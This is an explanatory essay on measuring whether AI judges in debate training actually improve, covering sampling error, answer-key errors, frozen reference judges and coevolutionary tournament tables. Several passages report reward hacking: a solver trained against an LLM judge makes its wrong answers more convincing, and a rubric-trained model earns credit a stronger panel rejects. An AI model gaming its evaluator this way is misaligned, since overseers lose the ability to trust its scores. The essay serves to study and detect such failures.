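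In one experiment, researchers trained judges of five sizes to pick the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A verdict counted as correct if it matched that of a "Gold" judge, a larger model trained on the votes stories had received on Reddit. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. The researchers then froze each judge and used it to train a writer. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating from Gold.

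Raychev and colleagues found a similar result within a single judge's training. They saved a reasoning judge at seven points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint at 79.2% trained a better writer than the final one at 82.3%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have chosen the wrong checkpoint.

I would be careful with this result. The two kinds of judge differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned. Gold is also a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the verdict-only judge's writer produced at its peak began with the same line, which most readers would not consider good creative writing. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare stories from the two kinds of writer, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is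 close to chance. I conclude only that accuracy on a fixed set doesn't settle which judge to train with.

### Sampling error

An unchanged judge will get a different score on a different set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for estimating how much of a difference could be chance. For a judge with accuracy A on n independent questions, the standard error is √[A(1 − A)/n]. With 75% accuracy and 1,000 questions, that is 1.37 percentage points. If two such judges are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 1.94 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points, which is larger than many of the gains developers hope to detect.

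Pairing the verdicts shrinks the margin. Suppose both judges rule on the same 1,000 outputs. The early judge gets 750 right and the late judge 780. On most outputs they are both right or both wrong, and these say nothing about which judge is better. Let b be the number of outputs on which only the late judge is right and c the number on which only the early judge is. Then:

gain = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

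If b is 60 and c is 30, the gain is 3 points with a margin of about 1.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. Treating the same scores as unpaired would give a margin of 3.7 points, too wide to distinguish the gain from chance. Pairing helps more when the two judges agree more about which outputs are easy, and two checkpoints of one judge usually agree a lot. The benefit is smaller along the diagonal, because the judges share the questions but not the debater's outputs.

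Estimating the interaction takes more data than a single comparison because it combines four cells. If each cell had its own 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the interaction's margin of error would be about 5.4 points. For runs with many checkpoints, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models that answer the same questions.

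The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent questions, and several attempts at one question are not independent. Agnihotri and Kapoor's 25,600 solutions came in groups of eight attempts at the same problem, and in 57% of the groups the solver got all eight right or all eight wrong, so they provide much less information than solutions to 25,600 separate problems would. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for groups of questions about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. It estimates the error by resampling whole questions, with everything that belongs to them.

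Scores also vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Repeated sampling reduces only the noise in the answers, which can be large enough to matter. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one solver checkpoint twice on the same 500 problems, it scored 74.85% and then 73.90%.

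### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the judge's verdict. A correct verdict then counts as correct with probability 1 − e, and an incorrect one counts as correct with probability e. The measured accuracy is:

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% of the labels wrong, a gain of 10 points shows up as 9, and a perfect judge scores 95%. Random label mistakes make progress look smaller than it is, but they can't make it appear where there is none.

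Scripts that check maths answers sometimes reject a right answer in an unusual format, which can badly distort the false-positive rate when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and the script wrongly rejects 2% of those, or 18. A perfect judge accepts all 900 right answers and rejects the other 100. But the script has marked 118 answers wrong, and the judge accepted 18 of them, so its measured false-positive rate is 15% when the true rate is zero. Reading the answers that the judge accepted and the script marked wrong is tedious, but it catches these errors.

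Mistakes that the judge and the answer key share are worse, because they can raise measured accuracy when the judge has not improved. If a language model supplied the labels, a judge in training may come to make the same mistakes as that model, and the key will count them as correct. A key may also be correct but too narrow. For example, a script that checks only final answers will count a verdict as correct when the judge accepts a right answer that the debater supported with a bad argument.

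### Using the same questions again and again

Held-out questions lose their value when developers use them to make choices. If 20 judge checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 75%, and their errors on 1,000 questions were independent, the best of them would score about 77.6% on average through luck alone. Real checkpoints make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

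The problem gets worse when each choice depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. This classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out set but was no better than guessing on fresh data.

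The same thing happens with real analysts. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle contests in which entrants often scored noticeably better on a test set they could try repeatedly than on one used only once.

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm for safely reusing held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares its scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, the analyst gets only the training score and learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as not too many of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the limit on queries that reveal overfitting grows only with the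 square of the set's size, and proposes a stricter version that answers only yes or no.

Thresholdout may be too coarse for choosing between judge checkpoints. In the experiment with random data, its threshold was 0.04, so its answers could be off by up to 4 points, which is more than the difference between many checkpoints. A simpler precaution is to keep two sets of questions, one for choosing checkpoints and one that isn't used until the choice is final. In the scaling study of story judges, Raychev and colleagues used the same 1,000 records to validate Gold, validate the smaller judges and supply the prompts for testing the writers. They acknowledge that these checks are therefore not independent.

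### Tasks that have no answer key

Even with larger and cleaner test sets, the questions with known answers may still be unlike those for which people need oversight. Developers can test a judge on competition maths because the answers are easy to check, but they would like to use it on research plans or large software projects, where often nobody can say for sure whether the judge was right.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that this kind of transfer is uneven. They calibrated their judge on maths answers alone, and its calibration error fell in all four of the other subjects they tried. But before calibration, its confident verdicts were much more reliable in some subjects than in others. Answers to which it gave a probability above 0.9 were right 87% to 94% of the time in maths, general knowledge and instruction following, but 76% of the time in graduate-level science and 74% in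 programming. The judge was also overconfident on the hard maths problems described earlier, although it had been slightly underconfident on the broader set.

They attribute the problem in programming to the judge reading code without running it, so it can't detect unusual cases where the code fails. They could measure the problem only because the benchmark included hidden tests for such cases.

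## Using a frozen reference judge

When there is no answer key, developers can still compare a co-trained judge with a frozen reference judge, whose verdicts aren't used to reward the debater or the trained judge. An early copy of the trained judge can serve as the reference and show how the debaters have changed. A separate, stronger model can also substitute for the missing answers, which an early copy can't do because there is no particular reason to expect its verdicts to be right.

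### An early copy of the judge

Testing a frozen early copy of the judge on every debater checkpoint fills one row of the accuracy table. Suppose the copy is 70% accurate on the early debater and 58% on the late one. This drop doesn't show that the current judge kept up while the debater outgrew the old one, though a developer might read it that way. The early copy's results would be the same whether the current judge was 70%, 58% or 50% accurate on the late debater.

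Both judges have to rule on the same outputs. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes a way to do this with little extra compute. GPT-5.4 judged the training run. To find out how well the model in training could have done that job, the researchers re-sent each step's judging requests, word for word, to the model's checkpoint from one step earlier. A second training run with the new judge would have produced different outputs, making it hard to separate differences between the judges from differences between the policies they shaped. The paper says that the results measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not correctness.

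Comparing the judges also requires a way to tell which one is right when they disagree. In the earlier example of paired verdicts, the early and late judges disagreed on 90 of 1,000 outputs, and labels showed that the late judge was 3 points more accurate. Without labels, the change in accuracy could be anything from −9 to +9 points.

Only the 90 outputs on which the judges disagree need labels to measure the gain on the whole set, because outputs on which they agree cancel out of the comparison. Those labels don't give either judge's accuracy, since both could be wrong about many of the other 910.

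### The hidden-anchor study

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, combined a frozen early judge with a hidden answer key. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The same model judged the answers without seeing the key. Training used pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question, and made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

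Zhou also checked the final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. This check, which the paper calls a hidden anchor, never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward.

During self-play, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct went from 0.21 to 0.20. Calculated from the published error rates, the judge's accuracy fell from about 48% before training to about 27% after, when rejecting every answer would have scored 80%.

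Because the same model was both solver and judge, a rising pass rate could have come from a more lenient judge. So, on a subset of 128 questions, Zhou used the frozen base model to judge the solver's wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. In the same test with larger models, acceptance rose from 44% to 93% for Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 89% for Qwen3-14B. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the solver's mistakes had become more convincing. The accepted mistakes were also shorter on average than before, and were cleanly laid out with bad arithmetic, which is evidence against a simple length or formatting trick.

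A control run rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of for winning the judge's approval. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than a point, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

This setting left unusually large room for a gap, though. Zhou limited the solver to a brief trace and a final answer to keep accuracy low on easy questions. The pass rate can't go above 100%, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason at length, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap ended at only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model was already 89% truthful, the judge's pass rate was slightly below the actual accuracy.

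The gap can be small even when the judge misses many of the wrong answers. In one run with full reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap was only 9 points because few answers were wrong.

Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat, and it did not rise in the other two. A single run without such a rise is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

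### Showing the answers to other judges

A different judge might have noticed. Zhou gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges from other model families and to larger Qwen judges. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver's own model) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
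| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Three-family panel | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

Llama, Gemma and the two larger Qwen models had no part in training, but they too became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the end, Llama barely distinguished them, accepting 65% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones. Its false positives alone make it look the most robust, because they don't show that it also began to reject more right answers.

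The panel's rise from 0.438 to 0.552 comes from the mildest of three runs. The average across all three rose from 0.436 to 0.651. Requiring all three judges to agree was hardly better than using Llama alone. In the mildest run, the panel accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges' mistakes had been independent. Training created much of this agreement. Of the 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 were to questions where none of them had accepted the solver's earlier answer.

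Changing the judging procedure worked far better than changing the judge. When Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own final answer before comparing, with the solver's answer still visible, cut this to 1.2%. The answers it wrote down were right 97% of the time, so the judge had been able to solve these problems all along, but seeing the solver's answer had anchored it.

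The commitment helps because a judge whose answer is independent of the solver's accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which is about 7% here. Under the "solve it yourself" instruction, the judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

The method needs a final answer that a script can compare, and a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, committing to its own solution first made Qwen3-1.7B a worse judge, because most of its solutions were wrong. Zhou also notes that these experiments had only one solver, and that in a debate an opponent might have exposed the errors.

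### A stronger judge in place of an answer key

Essays and medical advice often have no answer key to withhold, so developers use a stronger model instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria for a good answer (a rubric), and a frozen training judge marked each criterion as met or not. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria, for evaluation only.

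With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. To find out what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run, but it stayed between 15% and 21% when the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with the panel's scores. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

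If this measure were used with a co-trained judge, a criterion could become newly credited because the judge had changed. The same version of the judge would therefore have to mark the answers from both checkpoints.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth", and one of their results shows why. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model had become more complete but also less accurate and much wordier, and the rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Zhou found a similar sensitivity when Llama judged computer programs. On the same programs, its pass rate was 11 points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one. Freezing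 a reference judge therefore has to include freezing its instructions.

### When the reference is wrong

Suppose the reference is wrong about a fraction e of the outputs. Let R be the trained judge's gain in accuracy on the outputs the reference gets right, and W its gain on those the reference gets wrong. With yes-or-no verdicts:

gain in accuracy = (1 − e)·R + e·W

gain in agreement with the reference = (1 − e)·R − e·W

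If R and W are equal, the gain in agreement is the gain in accuracy multiplied by 1 − 2e, the same understatement that random mistakes in an answer key produce. If they differ, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. For example, if the reference wrongly accepts 50 of 1,000 outputs, and the only change between the early and late judge is that the early one rejects all 50 and the late one accepts them, agreement rises by 5 points and accuracy falls by 5.

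Shared errors like these are common. Two judges' errors are correlated if they tend to fall on the same items. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from equally accurate independent judges.

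More capable judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a standard set of answer pairs. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

The same problem arises more directly when the reference also supplies the judge's training labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a small reward model in each of four rounds and compared it with a larger frozen "gold" model, which had also labelled the training data. The gap between their scores narrowed, with diminishing gains after the third round. Using one model for both is fine in a simulation, where it defines the truth, but in a real run a narrowing gap would only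 show that the judge had learned to imitate its reference.

The formulas also cover the opposite failure, in which the debater's arguments get better and the reference can't follow them. If the reference wrongly rejects 50 sound arguments and the trained judge learns to accept them, the judge's accuracy rises by 5 points while its agreement with the reference falls by 5. An early copy of the judge is especially prone to this, because training is meant in part to teach the judge to follow such arguments. A stronger reference postpones the problem until the debater catches up. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

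Finally, developers can end up optimising for a reference judge's scores without using them as a reward. If they keep whichever checkpoint the judge scores highest, they select partly for its mistakes, as with a reused test set. Zhou measured the effect of selection alone by having Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. With one program per problem, the share the model judged correct was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the real tests. When the model picked the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, although the chosen programs passed the real tests about as often as before (29% against 27%). Picking one checkpoint out of 20 is much milder than picking separately for every problem, but it biases the judge's scores in the same direction.

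Keeping a judge out of the reward may not protect it either. When Zhou trained the solver to satisfy the three-family panel, the share of the solver's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

### Choosing several references

A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably achieve that. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models, where the correlation was 0.40 for judges from the same company and 0.42 for judges from different ones. Mixing strong and weak models made more difference. The correlation between a frontier judge and a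 small open-weight one was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8.

More independent votes don't guarantee a better verdict. That mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while the three frontier judges from different companies were right 93.3%. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. Reporting each reference separately seems wiser than taking a vote, because a vote would hide disagreements that serve as a warning.

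### Hiding the evaluators

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further in separating evaluation from training. It trains a model on writing and role-play while an AI designer revises the reward system, including its criteria and how it combines scores. Every five steps, the designer studies recent outputs, drafts several changes to the reward system and tests them on the same saved outputs. It then adopts one change or keeps the current system.

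Three outside models, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, judged the final results. They weren't told which method had produced each output or shown the training rewards or the reward system. A separate audit counted known shortcuts, such as invented statistics that make an essay look authoritative. The researchers fixed the list of shortcuts in advance, using only outputs from the untrained model, and kept it from the designer. On 60 outputs, two AI auditors' labels matched the human majority label 90% and 88% of the time.

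The model trained with EvoRS ranked first under all three judges on both tasks. In writing, 6.5% of its outputs contained a listed shortcut, compared with 7.7% for the untrained model and 13.8% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. In role-play, DeepSeek scored the fixed-rubric model 1.2 points above the untrained one, GLM scored it 4.1 points below, and GPT scored the two almost the same. A developer who used only one of these judges as a reference could have concluded that the fixed rubric helped, hurt or made almost no difference.

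These scores measure the trained model, so they are only indirect evidence that the reward system improved. In one ablation, using the final reward system unchanged from the start gave a role-play score of 60.6, compared with 65.7 for the full method. This further complicates the inference, because the final version was evidently not a better judge at every stage of training. The designer and one of the evaluators may also favor similar outputs, since the designer was GPT-5.4 and the evaluator was a later GPT model. Hidden evaluators also stop being hidden once someone uses their scores to design the next run.

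### Checking and replacing the reference

For these reasons, occasional human labels are hard to avoid. Labelling only the disagreements between two judge checkpoints measures a gain with the fewest labels, but errors that the trained judge and the reference share occur where those two agree. People therefore also need to label a random sample of those agreed verdicts. The sample has to include recent outputs, because a reference that was reliable on last month's debater may not be reliable on the current one. The fixed, human-graded items that Li used to detect drift would reveal that a provider had changed the reference without notice, but not that the debater had learned to fool it.

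The reference eventually needs replacing, because the debaters have outgrown it or because it is no longer available. One judge became unavailable midway through *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay grading, which also found that upgrading a judge within the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. A developer who switched references abruptly could easily mistake such a shift for progress or collapse.

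When a reference judge is replaced, the effect of the switch can be measured during an overlap period in which the old and new references score the same items, including labelled ones and saved outputs from several checkpoints. If the trained judge agrees with the old reference on 82% of the latest outputs and with the new one on 76%, the 6-point drop comes from the switch. The labelled items help to show which reference is more accurate.

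The next step depends on how the two sets of scores differ. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the new scores only if the whole scale has shifted. If items have changed places in the ranking, no adjustment will restore the old order, and the new judge has to re-score the earlier material. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, they advise against using it. Re-scoring is possible only if the developers have kept the old debaters' transcripts, so they have good reason to save them from the beginning.

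## Playing checkpoints against one another

Saved transcripts let developers compare judges on old material. If they save the judges too, every judge from a run can rule on every debater from it, which fills in the whole accuracy table instead of one row or column. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the judge and the debater at the same points in the run, with the instructions and sampling settings in use at the time.
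2. Choose the pairings. Ten saved points allow 10 × 10 = 100 of them.
3. Run every pairing on the same held-out questions.
4. Check the verdicts against the answer key and enter the accuracy of judge i on debater j in cell A(i, j).
5. Compare the judges down each column and the debaters along each row.

In a debate between two models, both debaters in a cell would normally come from the same checkpoint. Mixing their checkpoints adds a third dimension, so ten checkpoints of each model would allow 1,000 combinations of judge and debaters. Developers can also freeze the judge and pair only the debaters' checkpoints with each other, as Kenton and colleagues did at Google DeepMind.

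The method comes from evolutionary computing, where a program scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with random changes and repeats this for many generations.

### Ancestral opponents and the master tournament

Cliff and Miller's 1995 table came from a simulation in which pursuers and evaders evolved against each other. After a run, they tested the best pursuer and the best evader from every generation against the best opponents from its own generation and all earlier ones. They called the result a "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO) plot. Each small square represents one contest, and its shade shows the score.

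Cliff and Miller also drew the patterns they expected. With steady progress, a champion beats its opponents' ancestors, the oldest by the widest margin, so the shading changes smoothly across the plot. With regular cycling, it beats recent opponents, loses to some from a few generations earlier, and beats still older ones, which produces diagonal bands.

Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), added future opponents to the comparison. Their "master tournament" sets the champion of each generation against the opposing champions of all generations, so its results fill a square, while those in a CIAO plot fill a triangle. They used it on simulated wheeled robots. The predators had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast. A predator won by touching the prey before time ran out. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, and every robot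 competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

On average across ten runs, later champions did no better in the master tournament than early ones. Even in the best run, predators were about as likely to catch prey from later generations as prey from earlier ones.

The robots' behaviour explains this. Predators that chased their prey could catch prey that stayed still beside a wall. When the prey began to move fast, chasing stopped working. Predators that waited for the prey to come close could catch fast movers, so the prey went back to staying still, and chasing worked again. In the best run, the prey took up fast movement at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

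### A worked cycle

Rock–paper–scissors produces the same kind of cycle in its simplest form. Suppose Anna always plays rock. Ben notices and always plays paper, so Anna changes to scissors, Ben to rock, Anna to paper, Ben to scissors, Anna to rock and Ben to paper. Every change beats the opponent's current move, but after six changes both players are back where they started. Here are Anna's results when her first four versions play Ben's first four:

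| | Ben 1 (paper) | Ben 2 (rock) | Ben 3 (scissors) | Ben 4 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 1 (rock) | loses | draws | wins | loses |
| Anna 2 (scissors) | wins | loses | draws | wins |
| Anna 3 (paper) | draws | wins | loses | draws |
| Anna 4 (rock) | loses | draws | wins | loses |

The same result repeats along every diagonal, which is the banded pattern that Cliff and Miller predicted. Anna always loses on the main diagonal because Ben has just adapted to her, and she always wins one step below it because she has just adapted to him. Someone who compared only neighbouring versions would see each player keep beating the opponent's latest version, and might conclude that both were improving.

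Row averages also hide the cycle, because every version of Anna wins once, draws once and loses once against Ben's three different moves. For this reason, Bader-Natal and Pollack criticise the averages that Nolfi and Floreano plotted. Bader-Natal and Pollack's own measure compares the newest population with the oldest one still in memory, which shows the direction of change better. In this example, though, Anna 4 and Anna 1 are identical, so the comparison alone couldn't distinguish a full cycle from no change.

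### Tartan

Cartlidge and Bullock tested how well CIAO plots reveal cycles by simulating evolution in rock–paper–scissors, where they knew to expect cycles. In their first simulation, each player consisted of three probabilities, one for each move. Two populations of 20 players evolved for 256 generations, and each player played ten bouts against every opponent in each generation. Playing each move a third of the time is the best strategy, but the populations kept cycling around it. At generation 120, the best player in one population always played paper. Scissors took over in the other population within five generations, the first population then shifted to rock, and after about 45 generations its best player was again playing mostly paper. The CIAO plot had diagonal bands, though they became clear only after image processing.

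The second simulation used more complicated players. Each was a small machine whose next move could depend on the opponent's last one, and a mutation tended to change its play either abruptly or not at all. The populations still cycled, but irregularly. For example, one population's best player was stuck playing rock against paper from generation 23 until its population evolved scissors in generation 37. The plot was a patchwork of rectangles, which Cartlidge and Bullock call "tartan". Each rectangle of uniform shade represents a period in which neither side's champion changed much, and its edges mark sudden changes.

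For the third simulation, they kept the complicated players but removed selection, so every player had the same chance of reproducing regardless of its score. The populations now drifted at random, and the plot was tartan again.

This ambiguity affects much of the published work. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots in the literature. Ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform and showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Tartan is also consistent with random drift, though some researchers had read it as evidence of cycling.

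Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be much more common than regular ones, since useful changes rarely arrive at a constant rate. One cause of delay is disengagement, where one side gets so far ahead that its opponents all score the same. If every evader has a hiding place that no pursuer can find, selection can't favour the better pursuers, and both populations drift until a lucky mutation makes scores differ again. A debater is in a similar position if its judge accepts, or rejects, everything it writes.

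To separate cycling from drift, Cartlidge and Bullock marked the generations in which the best player of one population mostly played rock and those in which the best player of the other mostly played paper. With selection, paper in the second population always followed rock in the first, but with drift the two had no consistent order.

Developers could sort a debater's wrong answers by type of error at each checkpoint and record which types each judge misses. If the debater starts citing invented theorems soon after the judge stops catching them, and this happens several times in a run, the debater and judge are probably cycling. If the debater's errors change in ways unrelated to the judge's weaknesses, drift is more likely.

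### Local, historical and global progress

Cycling and drift are not the only alternatives to progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019) quote a 1979 list by Dawkins and Krebs, in which one side may also drive the other to extinction or reach an optimum, or both may get stuck at a local optimum. Even when a table does show progress, it matters which opponents it covers. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguishes three kinds of progress:

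- Local progress means that new players do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
- Historical progress means that they do better against all the opponents that have appeared so far.
- Global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents.

For an early and a late judge, the first two are easy to calculate from the table:

local gain = A(late, current) − A(early, current)

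historical gain = average of [A(late, j) − A(early, j)] over every saved debater j

With two saved debaters, the historical gain equals the judge part of the earlier split. The global gain would be the average over every possible debater, which nobody can measure.

Pareto dominance is a stricter standard than a higher average. It requires the late judge to do at least as well as the early judge on every debater and better on at least one. In the invented case of traded strengths, the late judge has an average advantage of .01, but neither judge dominates. Miconi notes that dominance often fails to rank two players, because each can beat somebody the other can't. Sampling error makes this even more common with judges, since a small chance dip in the score on one debater is enough to break dominance.

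Selection rewards only local progress, which can come at the expense of historical progress. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, gives a clear example. Simulated creatures built from blocks competed for control of a cube, and the researchers sampled every tenth champion from a 500-generation run. The eleventh champion sampled from one population beat all 50 sampled opponents, including those that had not yet evolved. A newcomer still replaced it by getting closer to the cube against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a counter-strategy that beat the newcomer but would have failed against the old champion. A developer who always keeps the judge with the best accuracy on the current debater could lose a better judge in the same way.

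### Training against past champions

An obvious remedy is to keep the old opponents and train against them too. Rosin and Belew proposed storing past champions in a "Hall of Fame" for this purpose. Selection then also rewards historical progress.

Nolfi and Floreano chose each robot's ten test opponents at random from the champions of all previous generations. In the basic set-up, scores in the master tournament rose during the run, sudden switches of strategy became less common, and the resulting champions tended to beat those from ordinary training. But their advantage was smaller than one would expect from the difference between the two tables.

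They then gave the prey a camera with a wide field of view, which let the prey refine their escapes instead of switching strategy. Training now produced progress in the master tournament both with and without the store of past champions, and more with it. But the method that showed more progress in the tournament did not reliably produce better robots. When robots from the two kinds of training met, those trained without the store tended to win, though the results varied a lot between runs. One comparison favored the store: predators trained with it caught prey trained without it more easily than prey trained with it.

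Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that as the store grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the tests, so there is less pressure to deal with anything new. A store that drops its oldest members may avoid this problem. In his own experiments with simulated creatures, Miconi tested each creature against the current opposing champion and three drawn at random from the previous 15 generations. This started more slowly than training against the three best current opponents but beat it in the long run. It also seemed to do slightly better than training against four current opponents, but that difference could have been due to chance.

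A more basic problem is that a good table from a single run doesn't establish global progress because all the opponents come from that run. Miconi compares this to testing a classifier on its own training data. In a master tournament, a champion's past opponents are the ones its lineage adapted to, and its future opponents descend from them. Opponents from separate runs make a better test. In Miconi and Channon's experiment, they revealed large differences between champions that had equally perfect records against opponents from their own runs. Nolfi and Floreano also found that evolution from scratch could quickly produce robots that beat an individual champion, even one from a run whose table had shown progress.

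The same limit applies to an accuracy table. If the last judge is more accurate than every earlier judge against every saved debater, it has made historical progress, which is worth knowing. But all those debaters came from one run and probably share many tendencies, and the judge trained on them or on closely related ones.

### Time shifts in hosts and parasites

Biologists use the same design with bacteria and viruses, which they can freeze and revive later to test parasites on hosts from the past or the future. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues show in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* how such experiments can distinguish arms races from fluctuating selection. In an arms race, both sides keep accumulating improvements, so parasites do better against hosts from further in the past. Under fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to whichever host types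 are common, those types decline, and old types return.

Gandon and colleagues compare an example of an arms race with one of fluctuating selection. Buckling and Rainey grew a bacterium together with a virus that infects it. Viruses from later in the experiment infected the bacteria more often than contemporary viruses did, and viruses from earlier infected them less often, which fits an arms race. Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of pond sediment covering about 30 years. The parasites were best at infecting hosts of their own time and did worse on both past and future hosts, which fluctuating selection can explain but an arms race can't.

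A simple model shows why the length of the time shift matters. Suppose the share of hosts of a given type rises and falls in a regular cycle of length T, and the matching parasites follow with a lag. If the parasites come from D generations after the hosts, then the average chance of infection is:

infectivity = ½ + a·a′·cos(c − 2πD/T)

Here a and a′ are the sizes of the swings in hosts and parasites, and c is the lag, written as an angle. (The full version also has a factor for pooling samples from several generations, which flattens the curve.) With both swings at 0.3 and a lag of one-eighth of a cycle, the formula gives:

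| When the parasites lived, relative to the hosts | Infectivity |
|---|---|
| One cycle earlier | 56% |
| Half a cycle earlier | 44% |
| One-eighth of a cycle earlier | 50% |
| At the same time | 56% |
| One-eighth of a cycle later | 59% |
| Half a cycle later | 44% |
| One cycle later | 56% |

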